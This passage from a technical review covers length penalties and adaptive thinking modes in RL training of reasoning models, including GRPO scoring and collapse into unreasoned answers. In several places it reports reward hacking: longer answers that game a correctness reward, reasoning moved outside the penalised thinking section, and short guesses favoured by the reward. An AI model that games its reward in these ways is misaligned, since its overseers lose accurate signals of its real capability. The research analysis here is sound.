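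With a = 0.1, the KL term is 2.3 for a network that always stops after one step and zero for one that matches the prior, so it also penalizes stopping at once. With a = 0.9, always stopping after one step gives a KL term of only 0.1 and each further step adds 2.3, so the prior acts much like a simple penalty on the number of steps.

That was the one setting in which PonderNet failed the odd-or-even task. Banino and colleagues set β at 0.01, so always taking three steps would have added only about 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The penalty was again too small to make guessing worthwhile, which suggests that the network never learned to use the extra steps.

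With a = 0.1, the prior's average was 10 steps, and PonderNet solved the task and settled at about three. In a harder test, Banino and colleagues trained it on lists of up to 48 items and tested it on lists of 49 to 96. It was almost perfectly accurate and used about five steps, while adaptive computation time did no better than guessing. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet took 1,658 steps, while a network of the same design that used adaptive computation time took 10,161.

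### What a step count leaves out

Counting steps measures computation well only if every step takes the same amount of computation. In one of PonderNet's experiments, later steps take more. The network runs its encoder layer once per step, but it runs its decoder layer n times to produce an output at step n. Training needs an output at every step, so five steps require 5 encoder runs and 1 + 2 + … + 5 = 15 decoder runs, while ten steps require 10 encoder runs and 55 decoder runs. Doubling the steps from five to ten therefore more than triples the total number of layer runs, from 20 to 65.

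Graves speculates that networks trained at higher penalties on the odd-or-even task processed larger chunks of the list per step. This would save computation rather than game the penalty, as it does when a transformer fits more work into a single pass.

### Language models that choose a mode

The nearest equivalent in language models is a single choice, at the start of the response, between a thinking mode and a direct mode. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists eight released models, from seven companies, with adaptive or hybrid reasoning. It also describes measuring this choice by the share of queries on which a model starts a long chain of thought.

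*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trained a small model to begin each response with a control token, either "think" or "short". The model was first trained on paired long and short answers, so that both modes were about equally likely. In the reinforcement learning stage that came next, a correct short answer earned 1, a correct answer with thinking earned 1 − γ (with γ between 0 and 1), and any wrong answer earned −1.

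Within 120 updates of ordinary GRPO, the model used the thinking mode in fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses per update. It gave short answers to easy and hard questions alike.

Fang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO averaging its training signal over the tokens of a response. A control token followed by T tokens gets 1/(T + 1) of the signal. After the first stage of training, one version of their model averaged 1,004 tokens on MATH-500 problems in the short mode and 6,780 in the thinking mode. The "short" token therefore received nearly seven times the weight of the "think" token.

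That imbalance alone doesn't explain why the short mode won, because a wrong short answer pushes the model away from the short mode with the same extra weight. A simplified calculation helps. Suppose all responses to a question in the same mode have the same length, let p be the probability of the short mode, and let D be its average reward minus that of the thinking mode. On average, an update changes the model's preference for the short mode in proportion to

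p × (1 − p) × D × [(1 − p)/(T_short + 1) + p/(T_think + 1)]

The bracket is always positive, so for a single question the lengths affect the speed of the change but not its direction. But questions with long responses get less weight, and these are the hard questions where thinking is worthwhile.

In Fang and colleagues' results, the same version of the model averaged 433 tokens in short mode and 3,423 in thinking mode on GSM8K, and 3,023 and 18,880 on the 2024 AIME. At these lengths, and with both modes equally likely, a GSM8K problem moves the choice about seven times as strongly as an AIME problem with the same difference in reward. If γ is 0.5, the short mode's reward is 0.34 higher than thinking's on GSM8K and 0.29 lower on AIME. These differences are similar in size, so GSM8K problems push the model toward the short mode much more strongly than AIME problems push it toward thinking.

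The factor p × (1 − p) makes the collapse hard to reverse, because the model learns little about a mode it rarely samples. *Learning When to Think: Adaptive Reasoning for Test-Time Compute Allocation* (2026), which shares its main title with the AutoThink paper, calls this "routing collapse". It describes single-mode states as stable and mixtures as unstable, so even a small reward advantage for one mode can eliminate the other. Settling on one mode may be right for a single question, but it is a fault when the model settles on the same mode for every question.

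### Separating the choice from the answer

Fang and colleagues solved the problem by giving the control token a fixed weight of 0.001, regardless of response length, and averaging over the remaining tokens separately. The "short" token already had about this weight in a 1,000-token answer, so the change mainly strengthens "think". The collapse disappeared even though the reward was the same, so the discount on thinking can't have been enough to cause it on its own. The share of thinking first rose, because long answers were more often right, and then fell as the short answers improved. A weight of 0.5 made the choice of mode change faster, but Fang and colleagues warn that this can send questions to the thinking mode before the model has had time to learn to answer them briefly.

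*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that always thought before answering. Ordinary GRPO had no direct answers to reinforce, so the model kept thinking throughout training. *AdaptThink* therefore forced the model to think in half of its attempts at each question and to answer directly in the other half, and corrected for this by weighting each attempt by how likely the model was to produce it unforced. It still trained the first token together with the answer, but neither mode could disappear from the training data.

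A direct attempt also receives a bonus δ. The direct mode gains probability on a question only if

direct accuracy + δ > thinking accuracy

and the left side also exceeds the original model's accuracy. The default δ of 0.05 thus accepts a loss of up to five percentage points on a question in return for skipping the thinking.

| Model | Benchmark | Share thinking | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
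|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkless 1.5B | GSM8K | 13.3% | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 |
| | MATH-500 | 51.6% | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 |
| | AIME 2024 | 100% | 28.0% → 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 |
| AdaptThink 1.5B | GSM8K | 13.1% | 79.0% → 83.1% | 978 → 480 |
| | MATH-500 | 23.2% | 80.6% → 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 |
| | AIME 2024 | 59.6% | 29.4% → 31.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 |
| AdaptThink 7B | GSM8K | 0.4% | 87.9% → 91.0% | 682 → 309 |
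| | MATH-500 | 23.4% | 90.2% → 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 |
| | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 53.5% → 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 |

Both 1.5B models started from the same base model, but the two groups measured that base model differently, so only comparisons within a row are safe. All three models think most on the hardest benchmark, as they should. Thinkless did better on MATH-500 than a router that chose at random between a thinking model and a direct one. The router used the thinking model on 48% of the problems and scored 76.1%. Some of Thinkless's lead may come from its extra training.

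The choice of mode explains only part of the reduction in tokens. Thinkless used the thinking mode on every AIME problem and still used 61% fewer tokens, so that reduction came from shorter thinking. AdaptThink's smaller model used the direct mode for only 16% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, but its average response fell from 1,724 tokens to 1,055. If its thinking had stayed as long as before, the average would have been about 1,475. The share of direct responses is also a poor measure of how much reasoning a model skips if those responses contain reasoning that has reappeared after the thinking section, as Gan and colleagues found.

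The bonus does not explain the gain in accuracy either. With δ at zero, the smaller AdaptThink model still answered half of the MATH-500 problems directly, and its accuracy over the three benchmarks rose by an average of 5.5 points, compared with 2.4 at the default. At δ = 0.1, it answered 83.5% of the AIME problems directly and scored 26.7%, down from 34.8% without a bonus. That decline looks like an ordinary response to a stronger incentive to skip thinking. Each result comes from a single model, and Zhang and colleagues picked the training step that best balanced accuracy and length, which may make the default setting look slightly better than it is.

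Work in 2026 continued to treat the choice and the answer as separate problems. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) adjusts GRPO's scores to protect correct answers and the training signal according to response length. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports a collapse like the one in Thinkless, in which the model soon answers every question directly. It trains the first token with a separate entropy-based signal and the remaining tokens with the usual scores.

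*Switch-Reasoner* (2026) instead monitors how often the model uses each mode and how accurate each one is. If the direct mode is more accurate but underused, it penalizes thinking, and in the opposite case it penalizes direct answers. It also steers the share of thinking back when it goes outside set limits. The accuracy comparison could mislead if it pools questions of different difficulty. Fang and colleagues saw the accuracy of their thinking mode fall late in training because the model had learned to use it for the hard questions. A rule that compared the two modes' overall accuracy would then penalize thinking even though the model was choosing well.

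## How training with a length penalty collapses to answers without reasoning

A model trained with a length penalty sometimes shortens its reasoning for hundreds of updates without harm, then stops reasoning almost entirely and starts getting questions wrong. Several groups reported this collapse in 2025 and 2026, mostly in models trained with GRPO, but they disagree about the cause. Fang and colleagues traced the fault they found in GRPO to averaging the training signal over the tokens of a response. This collapse may involve a different step, in which GRPO turns rewards into scores.

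### How GRPO scores an attempt

For each question, GRPO samples a group of attempts and gives each one a reward. It then converts the reward rᵢ of attempt i into a score, usually called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Subtracting the mean reward gives an attempt credit only for doing better than the model's average attempt at the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all questions on the same scale, however much rewards differ between attempts.

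Suppose a model attempts a question twice and is wrong both times, using 100 tokens in one attempt and 101 in the other. The penalty is λ per token, whether the answer is right or wrong. The rewards are therefore −100λ and −101λ, with a mean of −100.5λ and a standard deviation of 0.5λ. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the shorter attempt a score of +1 and the longer one −1. Because λ cancels, the scores are the same whether the penalty is a hundredth of a point per token or a millionth.

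When two failed attempts differ in length by one token, GRPO scores the shorter one +1 and the longer one −1. With no penalty, a right attempt and a wrong one would also score +1 and −1, so GRPO reinforces saving one token as strongly as it reinforces answering correctly. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the two failures would score +0.5λ and −0.5λ, where λ is the penalty per token, and a small penalty would have a small effect.

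Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive the general case. If the reward is a task reward R plus λ times a length term S, then

A = [(R − mean R) + λ(S − mean S)] ÷ standard deviation of (R + λS)

When some attempts are right and others wrong, the correctness reward R dominates, and a small penalty weight λ has little effect. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, R is the same for each of them and no longer affects the comparison. λ then cancels, so its size makes no difference.

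A small penalty may not cancel completely. *CARE What Fails* (2025) adds a small constant, ε, to the standard deviation in its version of the formula. With ε at 0.0001 and a penalty of 0.000001 per token, the two wrong answers would score only about +0.005 and −0.005. But real attempts often differ by hundreds or thousands of tokens. If the standard deviation of their lengths is 1,000 tokens, the same ε reduces the scores by only about 9%.

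### When a tiny penalty takes over

The penalty takes over mainly on questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves, because its attempts are then more likely to be all wrong or all right. With 16 attempts at a question, a model with 70% accuracy gets them all wrong about four times in a billion and all right 0.3% of the time. At 20% accuracy, it gets them all wrong 2.8% of the time, and at 99%, it gets them all right 85% of the time.

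A length penalty applied only to correct answers has its full effect when every attempt is right and no effect when every attempt is wrong, since wrong attempts all earn zero. Favoring shorter attempts can still be risky when they are all correct, because the scores don't account for how often a short attempt would have failed.

A simple calculation shows how much accuracy training can lose this way. Suppose reasoning always gives the right answer to a question, guessing sometimes does, and the correct-only penalty is tiny. In a group with one guess and 15 reasoned attempts, the guess scores about +3.9 if it is right, because it is the shortest attempt, and −3.9 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore becomes more common if it is right more than half the time. Once half the attempts are guesses, guessing must be right about 84% of the time to become more common still. Reasoning would score better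 on the objective itself in both cases, because the penalty is too small to outweigh any noticeable loss of accuracy.

Applying the length penalty to wrong answers as well as correct ones extends the problem to hard questions. Suppose reasoning succeeds 30% of the time and guessing 5%, and a group contains one attempt of each kind. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the guess scores +1 when it is right and −1 when only the reasoned attempt is right, for an average of 0.05 − 0.285 = −0.235. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, the guess also scores +1 when both attempts fail, which happens 66.5% of the time. Its average rises to +0.43, so training favours guessing.

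### Eleven reward designs

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison of reward designs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each of 11 designs, changing only the reward. Each run used about 15,000 mathematics problems and lasted 1,200 steps, with 16 attempts per question.

In the central experiment, a correct answer earned 1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. A second length term, with a weight β between 0 and 0.10, applied to wrong answers. At β = 0, length affected the reward only for correct answers, which is the "correct-only" design. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. The table shows accuracy and average total tokens on the same benchmark during training.

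| β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

At step 400, all five runs looked successful. By step 1,200, four had collapsed, including one of the two that penalized length only on correct answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length term on wrong answers is the main cause, and that penalizing only correct answers leaves a smaller, random risk. Across all their designs, they count eight collapses out of eight with such a term and one out of six without it. These counts total 14, although they tested only 11 designs.

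Even the correct-only run that did not collapse did badly on harder problems, which its MATH-500 score alone does not show. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, about the same as in three of the collapsed runs. On AIME 2025 it fell from 30% to 10%, although that benchmark has only 30 problems.

The length term also counted only reasoning tokens, so the model could lengthen its answer without penalty. Lee and colleagues' criterion for collapse includes an average reasoning length below a threshold, such as 500 tokens for MATH-500. They date the collapse at β = 0.01 to step 600, when the average response was 1,598 tokens long. If they applied the 500-token threshold there, more than 1,000 tokens per response were outside the thinking section on average. That text may have been an ordinary write-up of the solution, or reasoning that had moved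 into the answer.

### Do the scores explode?

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to two effects. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the length term weakly but steadily favors shorter wrong answers. In groups with only wrong answers, they argue that the scores grow without limit as the lengths become more alike, and that the resulting "explosive" updates drive the model toward answers of zero length.

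The second part is mistaken. Lee and colleagues calculate a score of magnitude 1 for two wrong answers. In their proof, they then write this score as the difference in length divided by twice the standard deviation of the lengths, and let the standard deviation shrink to zero. But with two answers, the standard deviation is half the difference, so both shrink together and the ratio stays at 1. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) also note, in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, that with two samples, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

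Scores in larger groups are limited too. The squares of the scores average 1, so no score in a group of 16 can exceed the square root of 15, about 3.9. A group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal. Lee and colleagues report that, about 200 steps before accuracy fell, more than half of the groups in the collapsing runs had no variation in reward, which is hard to reconcile with exploding updates.

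A constant score can still do harm, because the pressure to shorten doesn't weaken as the answers get shorter. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* similarly notes that the variance of Arora and Zanette's standardized penalty stays the same whatever the lengths, so a group of answers between 300 and 600 tokens is still under substantial pressure to shorten. GRPO has the same effect on any continuous length penalty when all the attempts are right, or when they are all wrong and the penalty covers wrong answers.

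### Which wrong answers the reward favours

There is a more serious problem with the experiment. Lee and colleagues' derivation assumes that a wrong answer earns −βℓ, so shorter wrong answers earn more. But the reward they print for the experiment gives a wrong answer

−β × (1 − ℓ/L)

which rises with length. At β = 0.10, a wrong answer earns about −0.088 with 1,000 reasoning tokens and −0.039 with 5,000. The formula appears in this form in three places in the paper, so a single slip is unlikely. If the training code used it, the term pushed wrong answers to become longer and cannot have caused the collapse in the way Lee and colleagues describe.

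The results fit the printed formula slightly better. The runs collapsed at step 600 with β at 0.01, at step 800 with β at 0.05 and at step 1,000 with β at 0.10. Runs with a stronger term collapsed later, as one would expect if the term rewarded longer answers. But with one run at each setting, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

Results from the other designs are inconclusive. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer a fixed −1, whatever its length, yet accuracy fell to 55.8% at 1,005 tokens. ReCut gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, which also favours longer wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 65.6% at 943 tokens. Of the formulas Lee and colleagues print, only GRPO+LP clearly favours shorter wrong answers. It subtracts 0.3 × ℓ/L from every attempt, right or wrong, and ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens.

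There were also very few runs. Four of the five in the table collapsed, and if β had made no difference, there would still have been a two in five chance that the one survivor was a correct-only run. All five runs rewarded shorter correct answers, and the correct-only run that collapsed followed almost the same path as the run at β = 0.01, so rewarding brevity in correct answers may have caused all four collapses.

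The two-answer calculation remains valid, and other evidence supports the general warning about wrong answers. When Li and colleagues tried additive length penalties that did not depend on correctness, the model rapidly shortened its answers and lost task reward at every penalty weight. Training collapsed when they tried the reward used for the Kimi-k1.5 model, which penalizes wrong answers in the longer half of the group's range. However, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, rewarded brevity in wrong answers as well as right ones and saw no collapse. Their model averaged 4,658 tokens and 60.2% accuracy, compared with 2,710 tokens and 63.3% when only correct answers earned the reward. They used a variant of GRPO and included reasoning cut short at various points in the training data, so their results are not directly comparable with Lee and colleagues'.

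### Penalizing length too early

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, attribute the collapse to penalties that begin before the model can solve the task reliably. They trained Qwen3-8B with Arora and Zanette's reward at α = 0.2, which gives every wrong answer zero. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. By the end of training, the model used about a tenth as many tokens as it had originally.

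| Benchmark | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% → 94.6% | 2,370 → 250 |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% → 86.0% | 5,577 → 507 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.1% → 32.1% | 15,326 → 2,037 |

This case shows that training can collapse without a length term on wrong answers. Groups in which every attempt was right probably didn't start the collapse, because Dai and colleagues chose training questions that the model had answered correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Even at 75% accuracy, the top of that range, all 16 attempts in a group would be right only about 1% of the time.

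To test their explanation, Dai and colleagues applied the penalty only to the 20% of questions with the highest accuracy in each batch. Performance then held for at least 100 steps. This supports their explanation, but the change also removed the penalty from the other 80% of questions. Penalizing a random 20% would have shown whether the timing mattered or only the amount of pressure. They also observed that reasoning shrank quickly when the training questions were too easy, as expected if groups in which every attempt is correct add to the pressure.

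Results from Li and colleagues point more directly to those groups. They trained models with Arora and Zanette's reward for 800 steps at strengths of 0.01 and 0.2. On MATH-500, accuracy was 76.0% at the lower strength and 60.5% at the higher, compared with 87.2% for GRPO without a penalty. Answers averaged 1,349 and 1,265 tokens, so making the penalty 20 times as strong barely changed their length, as we would expect if λ often cancelled. On the harder AIME 2024, accuracy stayed at about 41% at both strengths. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias toward shallow reasoning on easier problems, where groups in which every attempt is correct are most common.

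### A diluted baseline and a mismatch with difficulty

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) offers two other explanations. In the first, a correct answer of length ℓ earns 1 − γℓ, a wrong one earns zero, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each. If four of 16 attempts are correct and those four average 4,000 tokens, GRPO in effect compares the length of each correct answer with 4,000 × 4/16 = 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, because the wrong answers add no length penalty to the mean. Peng and colleagues call this "dilution" and argue that it penalizes correct answers too heavily.

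The comparison length looks unfair, but it makes no difference to the choice between two correct answers. Their rewards still differ by γ times the difference in length. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct answer of average length scores

(1 − share correct) × (1 − γ × average correct length)

so the penalty does weaken the reinforcement of correct answers. If the correct answers have similar lengths, the division removes even this effect, because it gives rewards of 0.6 and 0 the same scores as rewards of 1 and 0.

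Peng and colleagues' own experiment also contradicts the claim of excessive pressure. When they compared lengths across the whole group instead of only among correct answers, responses on MATH-500 averaged 3,973 tokens rather than 3,248, with almost the same accuracy. Including incorrect answers appears to have diluted the pressure to be brief. They used a different training algorithm for these runs, one that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

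Their second explanation is that a fixed penalty suits only some levels of difficulty, so it removes necessary reasoning on hard questions. This has more support. Their method scored 21.9% on AIME 2025 with a fixed penalty and 26.5% with a penalty that relaxed on hard questions. The fixed version still used 8,992 tokens, however, so it lost accuracy without collapsing to unreasoned answers. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), accuracy fell from about 82% to 74% as reasoning shortened, which the paper also attributes to a fixed token penalty.

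Peng and colleagues also trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with a linear length penalty. Its responses on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, fell from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by less than four points. Difficulty doesn't explain these results, because a fixed penalty that was too lenient on easy questions should have produced the opposite pattern.

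### Badly balanced weights, and collapse without a penalty

Han and colleagues varied the weights on rewards for correctness and brevity. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 1.0 on brevity, their model averaged 2,710 tokens. Raising the correctness weight to 1.5 gave 4,547 tokens, while weights of 1.0 on correctness and 1.5 on brevity gave 4,482. Both averages were higher than the 3,974 tokens of a model trained with no reward for brevity. Han and colleagues call the long answers reward hacking, because longer reasoning raises the chance of earning the correctness reward.

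Poorly balanced rewards therefore led to long answers in this experiment rather than collapse. The paper's explanation doesn't make clear why a stronger reward for brevity would lengthen answers. When every attempt in a group is correct, the brevity weight largely cancels out, so these differences may partly reflect chance variation between runs.

Reasoning can also disappear without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened a model's responses to almost nothing, apparently because terse answers earned the outcome reward without reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on a single example for which bare answers earned a high reward. The model's responses shortened first, then its accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks fell.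 Researchers who see reasoning disappear under a length penalty therefore need a comparison run without the penalty before concluding that it was the cause.

### Collapse that the objective rewards

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, training raised the Llama model's average reward even as its accuracy fell, so the objective favoured the change. In Lee and colleagues' collapsed correct-only run, both accuracy and average reward fell, so training had moved the model to a policy that scored worse on the objective. Apart from a fixed bonus for correct formatting, a correct answer in that run could earn at most 1.3. At 59.6% accuracy, the collapsed model could therefore average no more than 0.775 on MATH-500, while the original model would have averaged about 0.97.

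The collapse that Dai and colleagues describe also lowered the average reward. With Arora and Zanette's reward at α = 0.2, correct answers receive about 0.9 on average, whatever the group's average length. Each attempt could still gain by being shorter than the others, but shortening all of them doesn't raise the average reward. The fall in accuracy on AIME 2024 cut it from about 0.67 to 0.29.

Gao and colleagues describe this kind of competition as a zero-sum tournament. They studied rewards for varied answers, not length penalties, but their proof covers any reward that depends on the rest of the group and treats its members alike. The proof also applies when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so removing the division would still leave some pressure toward shorter answers under a penalty like Arora and Zanette's.

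GRPO+LP produced both kinds of collapse at once. The table applies the GRPO+LP reward, accuracy minus 0.3 × tokens ÷ 8,192, to Lee and colleagues' results. The figures are approximate because the token counts include the final answer and the tests allowed longer responses than training did.

| Benchmark | Original model | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
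| MATH-Hard | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2025 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

On AIME 2025, the collapsed model got every problem wrong but still received a higher reward than the original, which solved 30% of them, because the penalty for reasoning outweighed the reward for the extra correct answers. On MATH-500 and MATH-Hard, the model at step 400 had a better balance of accuracy and length, which it lost with further training. The objective doesn't directly explain that loss, but training the model to answer the hardest questions without reasoning may have led it to do the same on easier ones.

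## Penalty designs that resist collapse

Most methods meant to prevent collapse apply the length penalty only to correct attempts, only once training is going well, or mainly to questions the model finds easy. Researchers at NVIDIA kept one of the crudest penalties, a fixed limit on length, and changed the training algorithm instead.

### Charging only correct attempts

Arora and Zanette's reward gives zero for every wrong attempt, so a model gains nothing by failing in fewer tokens. With their seven-billion-parameter model, a penalty strength (α) of 0.2 shortened responses on AIME 2024 from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. On the training problems, the penalty cut token use by up to half without lowering accuracy below its starting level.

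Some of this saving doesn't come from the penalty. Arora and Zanette also trained with α = 0, and responses on MATH and AIME still became shorter. Compared with that run, training with α = 0.2 saved 77% of the tokens on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME.

Arora and Zanette's training algorithm matters as much as their reward. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts at the same question but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. That division cancels the penalty weight α on questions where every attempt is correct. When Arora and Zanette added it, length and accuracy both fell sharply. Dai and colleagues used the same reward with the division and also saw a collapse, which is consistent with Arora and Zanette's results.

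A correct-only penalty still gives its highest reward to a short guess that happens to be right.

### A tolerance band and a delayed start

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, add two more restrictions in a method called Short-RL. They ignore small differences in length, and they suspend the penalty when accuracy is unstable. For a correct attempt of length ℓ, the length term is

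0.5, if ℓ ≤ shortest + τ

0.5 − (ℓ − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest), otherwise

where "shortest" and "longest" refer to the correct attempts at that question and τ is the width of the tolerance band. Wrong attempts get a length term of zero. So does every attempt in a batch whose accuracy is more than a set margin below the best batch so far.

With a band of 200 tokens and correct attempts ranging from 400 to 1,400 tokens, an attempt of 600 tokens gets the full 0.5, one of 601 tokens gets about 0.3, and the longest gets −0.5. Once all the correct attempts are within 200 tokens of each other, they earn the same reward, so there is no more pressure to shorten them. This is true even under an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation, because there is no difference between their rewards for the division to magnify.

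Yuan and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles involving two to eight people, with a band of 200 tokens and an accuracy margin of five points. Average accuracy was 93%, against 79% after ordinary training, and final responses averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. Arora and Zanette's reward gave 68% accuracy at 843 tokens in the same setting. In one of three mathematics settings, Short-RL cut final responses from 3,072 tokens to 1,700, while average accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.0%.

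The delay probably matters on the puzzles, because the model had to learn to solve them during the same training run. When Yuan and colleagues applied the Kimi-k1.5 length reward from the start, responses quickly became very short and less varied, and accuracy became unstable or fell. With Short-RL, the penalty was often inactive early in training and took effect as accuracy settled.

The band's position depends on the single shortest correct attempt, so one lucky guess can make acceptable attempts the most heavily penalized. Suppose two careful attempts take 900 and 1,000 tokens. Both are inside the band and get 0.5. If a third attempt is a lucky guess that takes 50 tokens, the band ends at 250, and the careful attempts get about −0.39 and −0.5.

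### Watching accuracy during training

Dai and colleagues penalized only the best-answered 20% of questions in each batch, which cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 47% over five benchmarks and raised its accuracy from 81.9% to 83.4%. GRPO without a penalty reached 82.3%. Penalizing every question but stopping training before the collapse cut tokens by 45% and left accuracy at 81.9%, so the main advantage of the selective penalty is that training can safely continue for longer.

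The selective rule protects hard questions, but it can't detect a general decline in accuracy. It always penalizes the top 20% of questions in a batch, so it would penalize just as many if accuracy fell on every question.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), adjusts the strength of the penalty to the trend in accuracy. A wrong attempt earns no length bonus, and a correct attempt earns

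1 + α × g(ℓ ÷ B), where g(x) = ln(1 + 5(1 − x)) ÷ ln 6

Here ℓ counts reasoning tokens, and the budget B is 85% of the recent average for correct attempts, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The logarithm is undefined when ℓ is at least 1.2B, which is only 2% above the average, so the training code must handle attempts that long separately.

The weight α starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at each adjustment, up to 0.50. If average accuracy has fallen by two points or more over the last 100 steps, α shrinks by 5% instead, but never below 0.01. After 1,200 steps, ACOER had cut Qwen3-1.7B's tokens on MATH-500 by 62%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 88.4%. GRPO with no length term also shortened responses, by 26%.

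The accuracy check can miss a slow decline. If accuracy falls 1.9 points every 100 steps, the check never triggers and α keeps rising, even though accuracy has dropped 19 points after 1,000 steps. Short-RL's rule would catch this decline because it compares accuracy with the best batch so far.

An average can also hide losses on hard questions. ACOER's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest of MATH-500's five levels but rose slightly on the three middle levels. The overall change was well within the two-point tolerance.

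A more basic problem is that ACOER uses standard GRPO, so reducing α from 0.50 to 0.01 doesn't reduce the pressure at all on questions where every attempt is correct.

The evidence that ACOER is stable also comes from one training run. One of Lee and colleagues' two runs with a fixed correct-only penalty also avoided collapse, without any accuracy check. ACOER did better than that run, but several more runs would be needed to show that its adjustments prevent collapse.

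### Scaling the penalty to difficulty

A designer can also charge less per token on hard questions. One version, ALP, uses the model's own success rate as the measure of difficulty. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give its reward as

correct − β × ℓ × max(share of attempts correct, 1/G)

where G is the number of attempts at the question and β sets the overall strength. With 16 attempts, each token costs 15 times as much on a question that the model solves 15 times as on one that it solves once.

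Under ALP, failing on purpose reduces the penalty per token but also lowers the average reward, as long as the undiscounted penalty, βℓ, is below 1. If p is the share of attempts that are correct, the average reward is p × (1 − βℓ) whenever at least one attempt succeeds. A more realistic problem is that ALP also penalizes wrong attempts. If every attempt at a question fails, the difficulty factor is the same for each, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, and the discount disappears on the questions that most need it.

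*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the penalty on correct attempts as the success rate falls, but keeps a fixed rate for wrong ones. The penalty begins only near the maximum length, and an attempt that reaches the maximum without finishing always receives the full penalty. Otherwise, a model could use up its whole budget on hard questions with little penalty.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* uses answer length as a sign of difficulty. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 + α ÷ √ℓ, where ℓ is its length in tokens, and a wrong one receives zero. With α at 4, shortening a correct answer from 600 tokens to 300 adds 0.068 to the reward, while shortening one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds only 0.008. This protects long reasoning whether or not the question needs it. If all of a model's attempts at an easy question are very long, the reward for shortening them is small.

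The seven-billion-parameter model in that paper kept most of its accuracy at α = 4, but at α = 10 its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 78.9%, from 92.4% before training. Scaling the penalty by difficulty therefore does not make a large penalty safe. The main comparison makes the smaller model's results look better than they should because it combines different settings. It uses α = 5 for GSM8K and AIME but α = 2 for MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.1%. At α = 5, MATH-500 accuracy fell to 81.9%.

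The trained model also mostly stopped using its thinking section on easy questions. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* reports that only 26 of 1,319 responses on GSM8K included a thinking section, compared with all 30 on AIME. The penalty counted the whole response, and total length fell, so the model had not simply moved its reasoning into the answer.

### A plain cut-off with better optimization

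Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have spent too much effort on the shape of the penalty. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. They blame three faults in the optimization for the accuracy lost in earlier attempts to train with such a cut-off.

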